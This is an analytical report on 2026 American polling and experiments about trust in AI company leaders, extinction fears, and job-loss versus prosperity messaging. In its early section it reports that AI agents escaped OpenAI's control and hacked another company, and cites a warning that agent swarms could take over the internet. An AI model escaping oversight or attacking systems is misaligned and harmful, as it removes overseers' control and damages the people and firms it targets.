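In August, Generation Lab polled 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 for the television network CNBC, asking which of nine technology leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each of the nine. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports distrust ranging from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. About 76% distrusted Dario Amodei. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports 71% for Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman.

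These figures are hard to interpret because Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%. Either respondents had no "don't know" option, or the pollster left those answers out. If people had to choose, someone who had never heard of Karp would probably have picked "don't trust", so part of his 81% distrust may reflect unfamiliarity. The poll also covered only young adults, the age group whose concern about AI had risen most.

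In August, Amodei wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", which he traced to decades of suspicion towards companies, governments and the technology industry. According to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), he did not think a public relations campaign could fix it, though "actually curing cancer" might help.

### The warnings and the White House accord

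In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and hacked another company. The incident was still in the news on 8 September, when the British researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people developing the technology sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) describes many responses from other researchers and from politicians in both parties.

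Four days later Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to "pace the frontier". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they could check safety procedures and report incidents. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and made the same promise, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman also put off OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety concerns.

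The call for a slowdown had critics. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that Amodei's proposals would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage, and called warnings about AI a "hoax".

At the end of September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and announced an accord in which six companies (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) accepted voluntary safety principles. The principles include working with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, the agreement includes no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord gives the public little evidence that the companies are trustworthy until the auditors publish findings.

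### What the polls found afterwards

The London firm Public First began polling Americans for *Politico* on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that, of 2,064 adults, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

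The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September. A second release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. Later that month Ipsos ran another poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, and ABC News reported it on 21 October in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

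| Poll | When | What the pollster counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 5 October | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Published 21 October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

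None of these questions measures trust. Their results differ by up to 40 points within about five weeks, probably mostly because of wording. The three highest figures all include people who gave a fairly mild answer, such as "moderate" or "somewhat concerned". The figures for strong answers alone are much closer together, at 37% in the *Politico* poll (almost certain or significant), 38% in Quinnipiac's (very concerned) and 33% in ABC's. These results suggest that about a third of Americans regarded AI as a serious threat to humanity's survival, and that another quarter to a third were uneasy about it.

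Even so, Americans worried more about other AI risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, extinction drew the smallest share of "high risk" answers, while 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News and YouGov, who interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found the same order. This finding came while a story about agents acting on their own was in the news, and it agrees with the experiments of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe.

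Most Americans agreed with the company leaders about the pace of AI. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States had to compete with China and expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. These results are consistent because people can support a temporary stop and oppose a permanent one. Support for regulation was even broader, with 86% in the Quinnipiac poll saying they would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed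 them down.

#### Trust in the leaders who gave the warnings

Americans could agree with the leaders without trusting them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

Disbelief in the warnings cannot fully explain this distrust. About half of the people in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders believed that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought the leaders said so to make their products look powerful. If three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders, many must think them sincere and distrust them anyway. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, a person can believe that Amodei is telling the truth about the danger (integrity) but doubt that he cares about the public's interests (benevolence), because his company continues to build the technology.

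The polls described here do not show whether trust in AI leaders fell after the warnings, because none put the same question about it to the same kind of sample before and after. Quinnipiac's 74% is not directly comparable with the 59% who had little or no confidence in AI companies in February, because Pew asked about companies through an online panel, while Quinnipiac asked about their leaders by telephone. People often judge a company more kindly than the person who runs it, as Morning Consult's +18 for the ChatGPT brand suggests. The 74% also falls inside the range of distrust that Generation Lab found among young adults in August, before any of the September events.

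Trust in politicians to handle AI was no better. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

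The accord's effect on opinion is even harder to assess. Quinnipiac had finished interviewing before Trump announced it, and AP-NORC had almost finished. The two Ipsos polls came later, but their published results do not include a question about whether the accord made people trust the companies more.

### How much did opinion change?

In Reuters's September poll, 39% of Americans saw AI's impact as negative, up from 36% in an earlier wave (*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). Each sample had about 1,277 people, so the three-point rise may not be a real change.

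The standard check is to divide the change by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two polls. The result is called z:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes, and p is the share in both samples combined.

1. The combined share is 0.375, so p(1 − p) is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234.
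2. The two samples give 1/1,277 + 1/1,277, or about 0.00157.
3. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.
4. The change is 3 points, so z is 3 divided by 1.9, or about 1.6.

Even if opinion had not moved, two polls of this size would differ by three points or more about 12% of the time, so the change falls short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance (z of at least 1.96). The "new high" is true of the people Ipsos interviewed, but it may not be true of the country.

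Rounding and weighting also make the result less certain. Reuters rounds its percentages, so the real gap could be anywhere from two to four points, which puts z between about 1.0 and 2.1. Pollsters weight answers to match the population, which usually adds uncertainty that the simple formula leaves out. Quinnipiac's stated margin of error accounts for this, and in March it was about 26% wider than the formula would give for 1,397 people. A similar adjustment would lower z for the Reuters/Ipsos change to about 1.2.

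A change within sampling noise may still be real. The 95% range for this one runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so the poll is consistent with no change or a fairly large rise. If opinion had risen by three points, two samples of 1,277 would have had about a one in three chance of detecting it. Reuters would have needed around 4,100 people in each wave for an 80% chance.

Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%. The two published margins of error (3.3 and 3.5 points) combine to about 4.8 points on the change, so the true change is probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, which makes a large jump in pessimism unlikely. Reuters and Ipsos's question about AI getting out of control also had roughly the same result, 62%, in October 2026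 as in August 2025.

Opinion on the pace of AI looks equally steady, although the questions differ. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 63% in Pew's February survey. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to nearly 100%. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly, so the 64% could represent a fall. More likely, opinion changed little, and unsure people tend to say the pace is about right when they have to choose.

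### Why the polls cannot settle what the warnings did

The warnings' effect on opinion is hard to measure, mainly because they reached everyone at about the same time, leaving no control group. The only comparison is with earlier polls, and the previous ones date from March 2026 for Quinnipiac and August 2025 for Reuters/Ipsos. Concern could have dropped over the summer and then risen sharply after Coxon's resignation, and both series would still look flat.

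In those same months, journalists and outside researchers kept uncovering new details of the July incident and others like it, and more than 15 states opened investigations into OpenAI. Communities fought over data centres, and candidates argued about AI before the November midterm elections. Even if concern had soared, it would be impossible to say how much was due to the company leaders and how much to the hack. People might reasonably react more to an AI system breaking into a company than to an essay about the possibility.

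When 62% of voters already believe that AI could threaten humanity, a new warning can convert only the other 38%, who are presumably the hardest to persuade. Similarly, in Kestin and Soares's study, the members of the Harvard audience who already knew the argument changed their views least. A yes-or-no question also misses changes in intensity. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI could conceivably get out of control, and lay awake worrying about it in 2026, would have given Ipsos the same answer both times. The strong answers in the *Politico*, Quinnipiac and ABC polls would be more sensitive to this kind of change, but the published results include no earlier figures for comparison.

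Pew and NORC could do better because both recruit standing panels and can interview the same people again. Pew already has answers from 3,488 adults in June 2026. Asking them the same question after September would remove the chance differences from drawing a new sample and show who had changed their minds. It still wouldn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the hack, although asking people what they had heard about each would help.

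The national figures may conceal shifts within each party. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. Trump came out against a slowdown between the two polls. Republicans may have followed him while Democrats moved the other way, which would leave the average about where it was.

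The 12-point difference among Republicans is probably too large to be sampling error alone. But YouGov and NORC recruit respondents differently, and two polls from different firms cannot establish a trend. The *Politico* poll, taken within three days of Amodei's essay, found a smaller partisan gap on a different question. In that poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the parties still agreed on the importance of keeping AI under human control, which about eight in ten adults called extremely or very important.

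## Do promises of prosperity raise trust, and do forecasts of job loss lower it?

Forecasts of job loss appear to lower trust in democracy. In experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States, people who read that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates reported less trust in democracy than people who read the opposite. There is less evidence that promises of prosperity raise trust, and it comes from descriptions of specific uses of AI, such as routine government work, not from forecasts of growth. Researchers have rarely tested whether either message changes trust in AI itself.

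The heads of AI companies predict both prosperity and job loss. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the same interview he described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. The following month Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away, but that the world would get richer so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before.

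Forecasts of prosperity and of job loss are compatible, because a country's total income can grow while many of its workers lose theirs. Together, they are good news only to people who expect to share in the gains.

### The gap between experts and the public

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It defined experts as people in the United States who had recently written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The table uses figures from Stanford HAI and shows the percentage of each group who expected each effect over the next 20 years. These percentages measure expectations, not trust.

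| Expected effect of AI | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| Positive for the economy | 69 | 21 |
| Positive for medical care | 84 | 44 |
| Fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| Not much difference to the number of jobs | 33 | 14 |
| More jobs | 19 | 5 |

The experts are much more optimistic than the public about work, but twice as many of them expect AI to lead to fewer jobs as expect it to lead to more. The 73% were answering a question about how people do their jobs, so an expert might have been thinking of a radiologist who reads scans faster, while a member of the public might have been thinking of one the hospital no longer needs.

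Public ignorance does not explain the whole gap. People who present papers at AI conferences know how the systems work, but most are not labour market specialists, and their field gains from AI's success.

Experts also expect faster change than the public does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, but its text and chart show 18%.) On questions about what AI will be able to do, the public's forecasts matched the experts' only 9% of the time, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases.

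The public was closer to the truth than the experts on at least one question. The experts gave AI a lower chance than the public did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million reward, and AI agents solved one in September 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll that TechRadar reported, 51% of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

People who expect slow change have reason to doubt any forecast of abundance or mass unemployment within a few years. Even the experts' median forecast of 18% of work hours is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, which covers roughly the same period.

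### Who expects to gain

People are usually less worried about their own job than about everyone else's. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 56% of employees said AI was not likely to replace their current job within five years, while 11% said it was very likely. According to Stanford HAI, North Americans and Europeans were also more hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs than on the job market. CBS News found in September 2026 that more American workers expected AI to make their work easier than harder, though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs.

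A worker can, without contradiction, expect AI to make their own job easier and leave fewer jobs for others. But if AI does eliminate a large share of jobs, some of the people who feel safe will lose theirs.

Attitudes to AI differ greatly by income. Ipsos (2026) found in its AI Monitor that people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI, the most positive about it and the most likely to use it. At every income level, though, more than a third were concerned that AI would replace their job within five years. Edelman's 2026 survey found a wider gap on a broader question, as 54% of low-income workers feared that AI would leave them behind, compared with 31% of high-income workers.

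One reason may be that richer workers already get more out of AI. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) reports that about half of American workers earning $100,000 or more use AI tools at least a few times a month, compared with a quarter or fewer of those earning under $50,000. Two-thirds of all workers polled expected AI to make things worse for workers. The Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned the poll.

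Many people in the wider public also doubt that AI's gains will be shared. In the Quinnipiac poll, 64% of Americans thought that AI would not benefit everybody, and only 8% thought it very likely to. In the UK, a King's College London survey found that 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment and that most were sceptical that its gains would be shared fairly, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*. So people may believe a chief executive who promises economic growth and still not be reassured. Their doubt is about benevolence, in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's sense, more than ability.

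Promises about medicine match what many people already expect. Twice as many American adults expected AI to be good for medical care as for the economy. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes about six possible effects of AI, including mass unemployment and higher living standards. Medical breakthroughs were expected by 82.6%. People may find it easier to imagine getting a new drug than a share of national income.

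Polls that offer a choice between more jobs and fewer also make opinion look firmer than it is. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026) sorted people by what they thought AI would do to workers, firms and consumers. About 37.5% saw mostly harm, and 33.5% saw benefits for all three, at least in some respects. Another 12% doubted that AI would have much economic effect, and 17% were very unsure. Those who saw mostly harm were more likely to favour taxing and regulating AI.

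### Experiments on forecasts of job loss

CBS News found that opinions of AI do not closely follow age or party, and that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. This correlation does not show which belief comes first, and neither does the link between countries' economic hopes and their liking for AI. Someone who already dislikes AI may expect it to cause unemployment, and someone who thinks large companies exploit people may expect them both to cut staff and to ignore safety. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read different forecasts avoids this problem.

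Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, ran an experiment with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the United States. Half of the participants read a scenario in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and half read one in which it creates more than it eliminates. In both countries, people who read about job losses reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI.

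ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls the effect "very large" but gives no figure. It may be large partly because each group read a strong forecast, so the gap between them combines any harm from the gloomy scenario with any benefit from the hopeful one. Without a group that read neither, it is impossible to tell which scenario had the larger effect. The participants were also imagining a future, and may have reported how they would feel in it rather than how much they trust democracy today.

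Granulo and colleagues also analysed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys jobs were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers allowed for political views, attitudes to technology and social background. According to ScienceBlog, the data date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale. This is just above the midpoint, so Europeans leaned only slightly towards thinking that AI replaces workers.

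The researchers warn that public debate focused on job losses may weaken democracy. In *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a press release from their university, LMU Munich, Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can shape AI's future, but their experiments did not test that message. A fall in trust could also be justified if large job losses are coming and governments have no plan for them.

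The date of the forecast seems to matter much less than its content. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American participants into groups and told them that "transformative AI" would bring job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group was told nothing about timing. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their own job, but did not meaningfully change their estimates of when job losses would come or their support for retraining or a universal basic income.

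ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024, when the earliest forecast was less than two years away. Participants may not have believed that forecast, which would fit the public's expectation of slow change. Menon and Zhang measured anxiety and policy support, so their result does not contradict the finding about trust in democracy.

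#### Three political speeches about AI and work

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the largest experiment on AI's economic effects in October and early November 2024, with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They randomly assigned people to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech.

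In the optimistic speech, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and pledged to promote AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

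The table shows how much each speech changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing. In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it.

| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
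| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |

All of these changes except the last are statistically significant. The pessimistic speech had more than twice the effect of the optimistic one on demand for intervention, although two-thirds of people already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. None of the speeches significantly changed people's estimates of their own chance of losing their job to AI, so the pessimistic speech seems to have made people more concerned about other workers or the economy as a whole rather than their own jobs.

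Battiston and colleagues describe the results as similar in the three countries, but the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 2.7 in Germany. Based on the published standard errors, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the speech had the same effect in both countries. The gap may still be due to chance, since it is one of many possible comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume that one speech works equally well everywhere.

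The design also has a flaw that probably affects some of the smaller results. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and some gave up. The control group did not have to pass such a check, so the groups that read speeches may have ended up with more patient participants. This could help explain the odd result that all three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. Battiston and colleagues got similar main results when they adjusted for differences in age, gender, education, income and employment, but those traits do not capture patience.

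The effects had disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. If the four groups were of similar size, the margin of error on the difference between any two was about 5 points. The second survey would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points, but could have missed one half that size. The American election and the collapse of the German government happened between the two surveys.

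Battiston and colleagues asked about trust in government, political parties, unions and tech tycoons at the end of the first survey, but their analysis covers only policies and petitions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that economic forecasts can briefly change what people want governments to do, but it provides no evidence about whether forecasts affect trust.

### Does good news about AI raise trust?

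People who read favourable news about a scientific advance trust it less if it involves AI. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a survey of 1,491 adults from an American probability panel in March and April 2024. Each person read three short texts, one each about language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI in all three areas, and the other half read about scientific advances without AI. After each text, participants rated how far they agreed that they trusted the advance "based on the information provided".

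People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones in all three areas, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. The medical gap is small. A randomly chosen person who had read about non-AI medicine would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person who had read about AI medicine about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The medical comparison is also the fairest, because it compared an AI system that detects cervical cancer with an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer. For the dating topic, some people read about romantic relationships with chatbots and others read about the brain chemistry of love. It is hard to know what trusting brain chemistry would involve, and a reader could distrust chatbot romance without distrusting AI in general. The language texts have the same problem, since they compared GPT-4 with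 research on how babies learn to speak.

Nikolova and Angrisani also asked whether people felt excited, felt afraid, understood the advance and thought it could benefit humanity. In medicine, differences in these four answers accounted for about 90% of the gap in trust, and excitement alone accounted for about half. Readers found the AI system less exciting than the experimental drug. But people rated trust and excitement at the same time, so the data cannot show that more excitement would have produced more trust. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether good news about AI raised trust above its starting level.

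Research on public services provides better evidence that a message about benefits can raise trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared descriptions of officials doing routine tasks with descriptions of AI doing them and bringing tangible benefits. Trust in government was higher among people who read about AI's benefits, with a coefficient of 0.36 (95% range 0.28 to 0.43), though it remained moderate overall. The increase makes sense because the message gave people a concrete reason to think the government would serve them better. The study measured trust in a government that uses AI, which differs from trust in the companies that build it.

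Other participants in the same research read about the risks of handing tasks to AI, such as becoming dependent on the system or being unable to assess or contest its decisions. In all of these versions, trust in institutions was lower than in the version in which humans did the tasks, and people's sense of losing control was much higher, with coefficients of 0.84 to 0.89. A government that announces quicker services can therefore gain some trust and lose it again when people learn they cannot challenge a decision.

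Messages about the benefits of AI products have had less consistent effects. In the German experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, a progress story about a medical chatbot produced clearly more trust than a risk story only when the article described the chatbot in neutral terms. Hoes and Gilardi also showed some people headlines about AI's benefits, but did not measure trust. None of these studies tested a promise like Altman's "massive prosperity", which is too vague to check and has no date attached.

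Trying the technology can improve people's opinion of it without any message. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 working-age British participants use generative AI in an online experiment. These participants became more positive about the technology and felt no more at risk of losing their jobs, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers interpret this as concern for society outweighing self-interest. That would also explain why the pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment increased demand for intervention among people who felt no less secure in their own work.

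## Does hearing both messages damage trust?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing catastrophe and prosperity messages together lowers trust in AI. In the closest one, which measured support for AI rather than trust, people who read both messages were slightly more supportive than people who read only the warning. Research outside AI is mixed. Contradictory diet advice makes people confused and resentful of advice in general, but official statisticians lose almost no trust when they publish the uncertainty around their figures.

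Many people suspect that hearing both messages damages trust. Donald Kendal argued this in an opinion column for The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, noting that Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton have each put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. To the average voter, he wrote, it can sound as if civilisation is playing Russian roulette and "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted". He cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. One poll cannot show what caused the negative feelings, and Kendal also blames science fiction, fear of unemployment, floods of low-quality AI content and an older distrust of big companies.

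### The claim and the experiment that would test it

The claim is that the contradiction between the two messages lowers trust by more than either message does alone. To test this, researchers would randomly assign people to read a catastrophe message, a prosperity message, both or neither, and then ask everyone the same questions about trust. The four groups' average scores are C (catastrophe), P (prosperity), B (both) and N (neither).

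The claim has a strong version and a weak version. In the strong version, people who read both messages trust AI less than people who read only the warning and less than people who read only the promise, so B is lower than both C and P. In the weak version, the combined effect is merely worse than the sum of the separate effects. Statisticians call the difference an interaction:

I = (B − N) − (C − N) − (P − N) = B − C − P + N

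If I is negative, people who read both messages trust AI less than the two separate effects would predict. In an invented example, trust averages 4.0 among people who read nothing, 3.7 after the warning and 4.2 after the promise. If the effects simply add up, people who read both will average 3.9. An average of 3.8 would support the weak version, and only an average below 3.7 would support the strong one.

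Comparing a company that only makes promises with one that also gives warnings, as commentators tend to do, cannot show whether the contradiction itself damages trust. In the example, adding the warning lowers trust from 4.2 to 3.9 even with no penalty for contradiction, because the warning lowers trust by itself.

Interactions are also hard to detect. With n people in each group, the standard error of I is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 780 people per group, or 3,100 in all. For an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 12,500 in all, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined.

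Researchers could borrow their trust questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey that separates trust in AI companies from trust in the technology. Its company measure averages three questions: how far people trust the companies, whether they trust the creators of language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trust the creators to control all current and future versions of an AI. This experiment should keep the three answers separate, because a warning about loss of control gives people a direct reason to answer "no" to the question about control, even if it convinces them that the company cares about safety. An average would hide these opposite effects. Researchers would also have to add a question about honesty, since none of the three covers whether the companies tell the truth, which a contradiction would most obviously put in doubt.

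The speaker matters too. If one named chief executive gives both messages, a reader can accuse that person of inconsistency, but if the warning comes from a scientist and the promise from an investor, the reader learns only that people disagree. A good experiment would test both arrangements and give the other groups additional neutral text, so that every group reads the same amount.

### Competing messages

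One theory predicts that mixed messages do little harm because they cancel out. Political scientists call a way of presenting an issue a frame, and a frame can change opinion by drawing attention to some aspects of the issue and away from others. According to Bingaman and colleagues, 2007 research by Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that a single frame can move opinion in its own direction, while two opposing frames can neutralise each other and leave people near the middle. If this holds for AI, people who hear both messages should trust AI about as much as people who hear neither. However, Bingaman and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Nisbet and colleagues as evidence against this cancelling effect.

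Bingaman and colleagues' experiment on support for AI had the four groups needed to test the claim. One group read both the warning and the hopeful sentence, in random order.

| What people read | People | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 469 | 2.50 |
| Hopeful sentence | 504 | 2.59 |
| Warning | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 473 | 2.55 |

The interaction is 2.55 − 2.41 − 2.59 + 2.50, or +0.05. The published standard deviations imply a 95% range from about −0.11 to +0.21, so contradiction probably did not lower support by more than about a tenth of a point. The evidence is weaker still for the strong version of the claim, because people who read both sentences were 0.14 points more supportive than people who read only the warning, the opposite of what it implies. Bingaman and colleagues did not count that gap as statistically significant after correcting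 for the number of comparisons.

The researchers had expected the group given both sentences to fall clearly between the other two, but it did not differ significantly from either. They suggest that the effects of single sentences were too small for any cancelling out to show. Oddly, the published overall average of 2.65 is higher than every group's average, perhaps because one calculation used survey weights and the other did not. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little.

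The experiment has other limits as a test of whether hearing both messages damages trust. It measured support for developing and funding AI, which is different from willingness to rely on it. Both sentences began with "Some say", so readers could not accuse a particular speaker of inconsistency. The experiment also ran in March 2020, when few Americans had heard the head of an AI company predict either outcome.

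The balanced speech in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues comes closer to a single person giving both messages, since one fictitious politician described both economic futures. It raised demand for political intervention by 4.0 points, almost the sum of the effects of the separate optimistic and pessimistic speeches (4.1), so the contradiction seems to have had no additional effect. However, the politician called the future uncertain, which may have kept the two messages from seeming contradictory. The analysis also did not cover trust.

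In two more recent experiments, no group received both messages. Silva Luna and colleagues measured trust, but each participant read either a progress article or a risk article. Brodeur and colleagues gave each participant either good or bad news about AI's environmental impact. Their results suggest that bad news may have a stronger effect than good news. On a scale from −100 to 100, the bad news lowered people's expectations about AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, and the good news raised them by 21. The bad news also lowered expectations about AI's effect on humanity by 11 points, whereas the good news had no clear effect.

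If catastrophe messages spread in the same way and prosperity messages do not, people who hear both will end up more negative than before, even if the contradiction between the messages has no effect. Brodeur and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the imbalance, that their good news was about energy-saving technology in buildings while their bad news was about AI in general.

### Contradictory advice

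Research on nutrition gives the best reason to expect mixed messages to damage trust. Rebekah Nagler, a health communication researcher at the University of Minnesota, surveyed 631 Americans about contradictory news on four dietary topics, including wine, fish and coffee. According to MJA InSight+ (2014), 72% reported medium or high exposure to such news. Those with the most exposure were more confused about nutrition, and the more confused people showed more "nutrition backlash", a negative feeling towards dietary advice and research in general.

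Nagler's survey measured exposure and confusion at the same time, so confused people may simply have remembered more contradictions. *Confusion and nutritional backlash from news media exposure* describes a later experiment that addressed this problem by randomly assigning 901 American adults, recruited on an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to different news about carbohydrates and fats or to control groups. Contradictory news increased both confusion and backlash compared with either no news or established advice on matters other than diet.

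For the claim about AI, the more useful comparison is between contradictory and consistent news on the same subject, because it isolates the effect of the contradiction. In that comparison, contradictory news reportedly increased confusion, with no mention of backlash. Confusion about what to believe is harmful, but a confused person may still trust the people giving the advice.

Backlash can also spread to advice that nobody disputes. The University of Minnesota describes a study, again led by Nagler, in which people who had already encountered conflicting health information were less receptive to campaign advertisements for widely recommended behaviours. Feelings of backlash largely explained the effect. If AI resembles health in this respect, people who are tired of hearing about both extinction and abundance might also ignore routine, useful advice, such as checking a chatbot's answer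 about a medicine.

The harm seems to depend on the source of the conflicting messages. Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021), in *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash*, surveyed 676 people in the UK. People who met conflicting advice on television or in online news were more confused. Those who met it from health professionals showed more backlash, while those who met it on social media and health websites showed less. People may expect disagreement on social media but resent it from a doctor. If so, contradictions from the scientists and executives who build AI would do more damage than arguments between strangers online. However, the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot establish cause.

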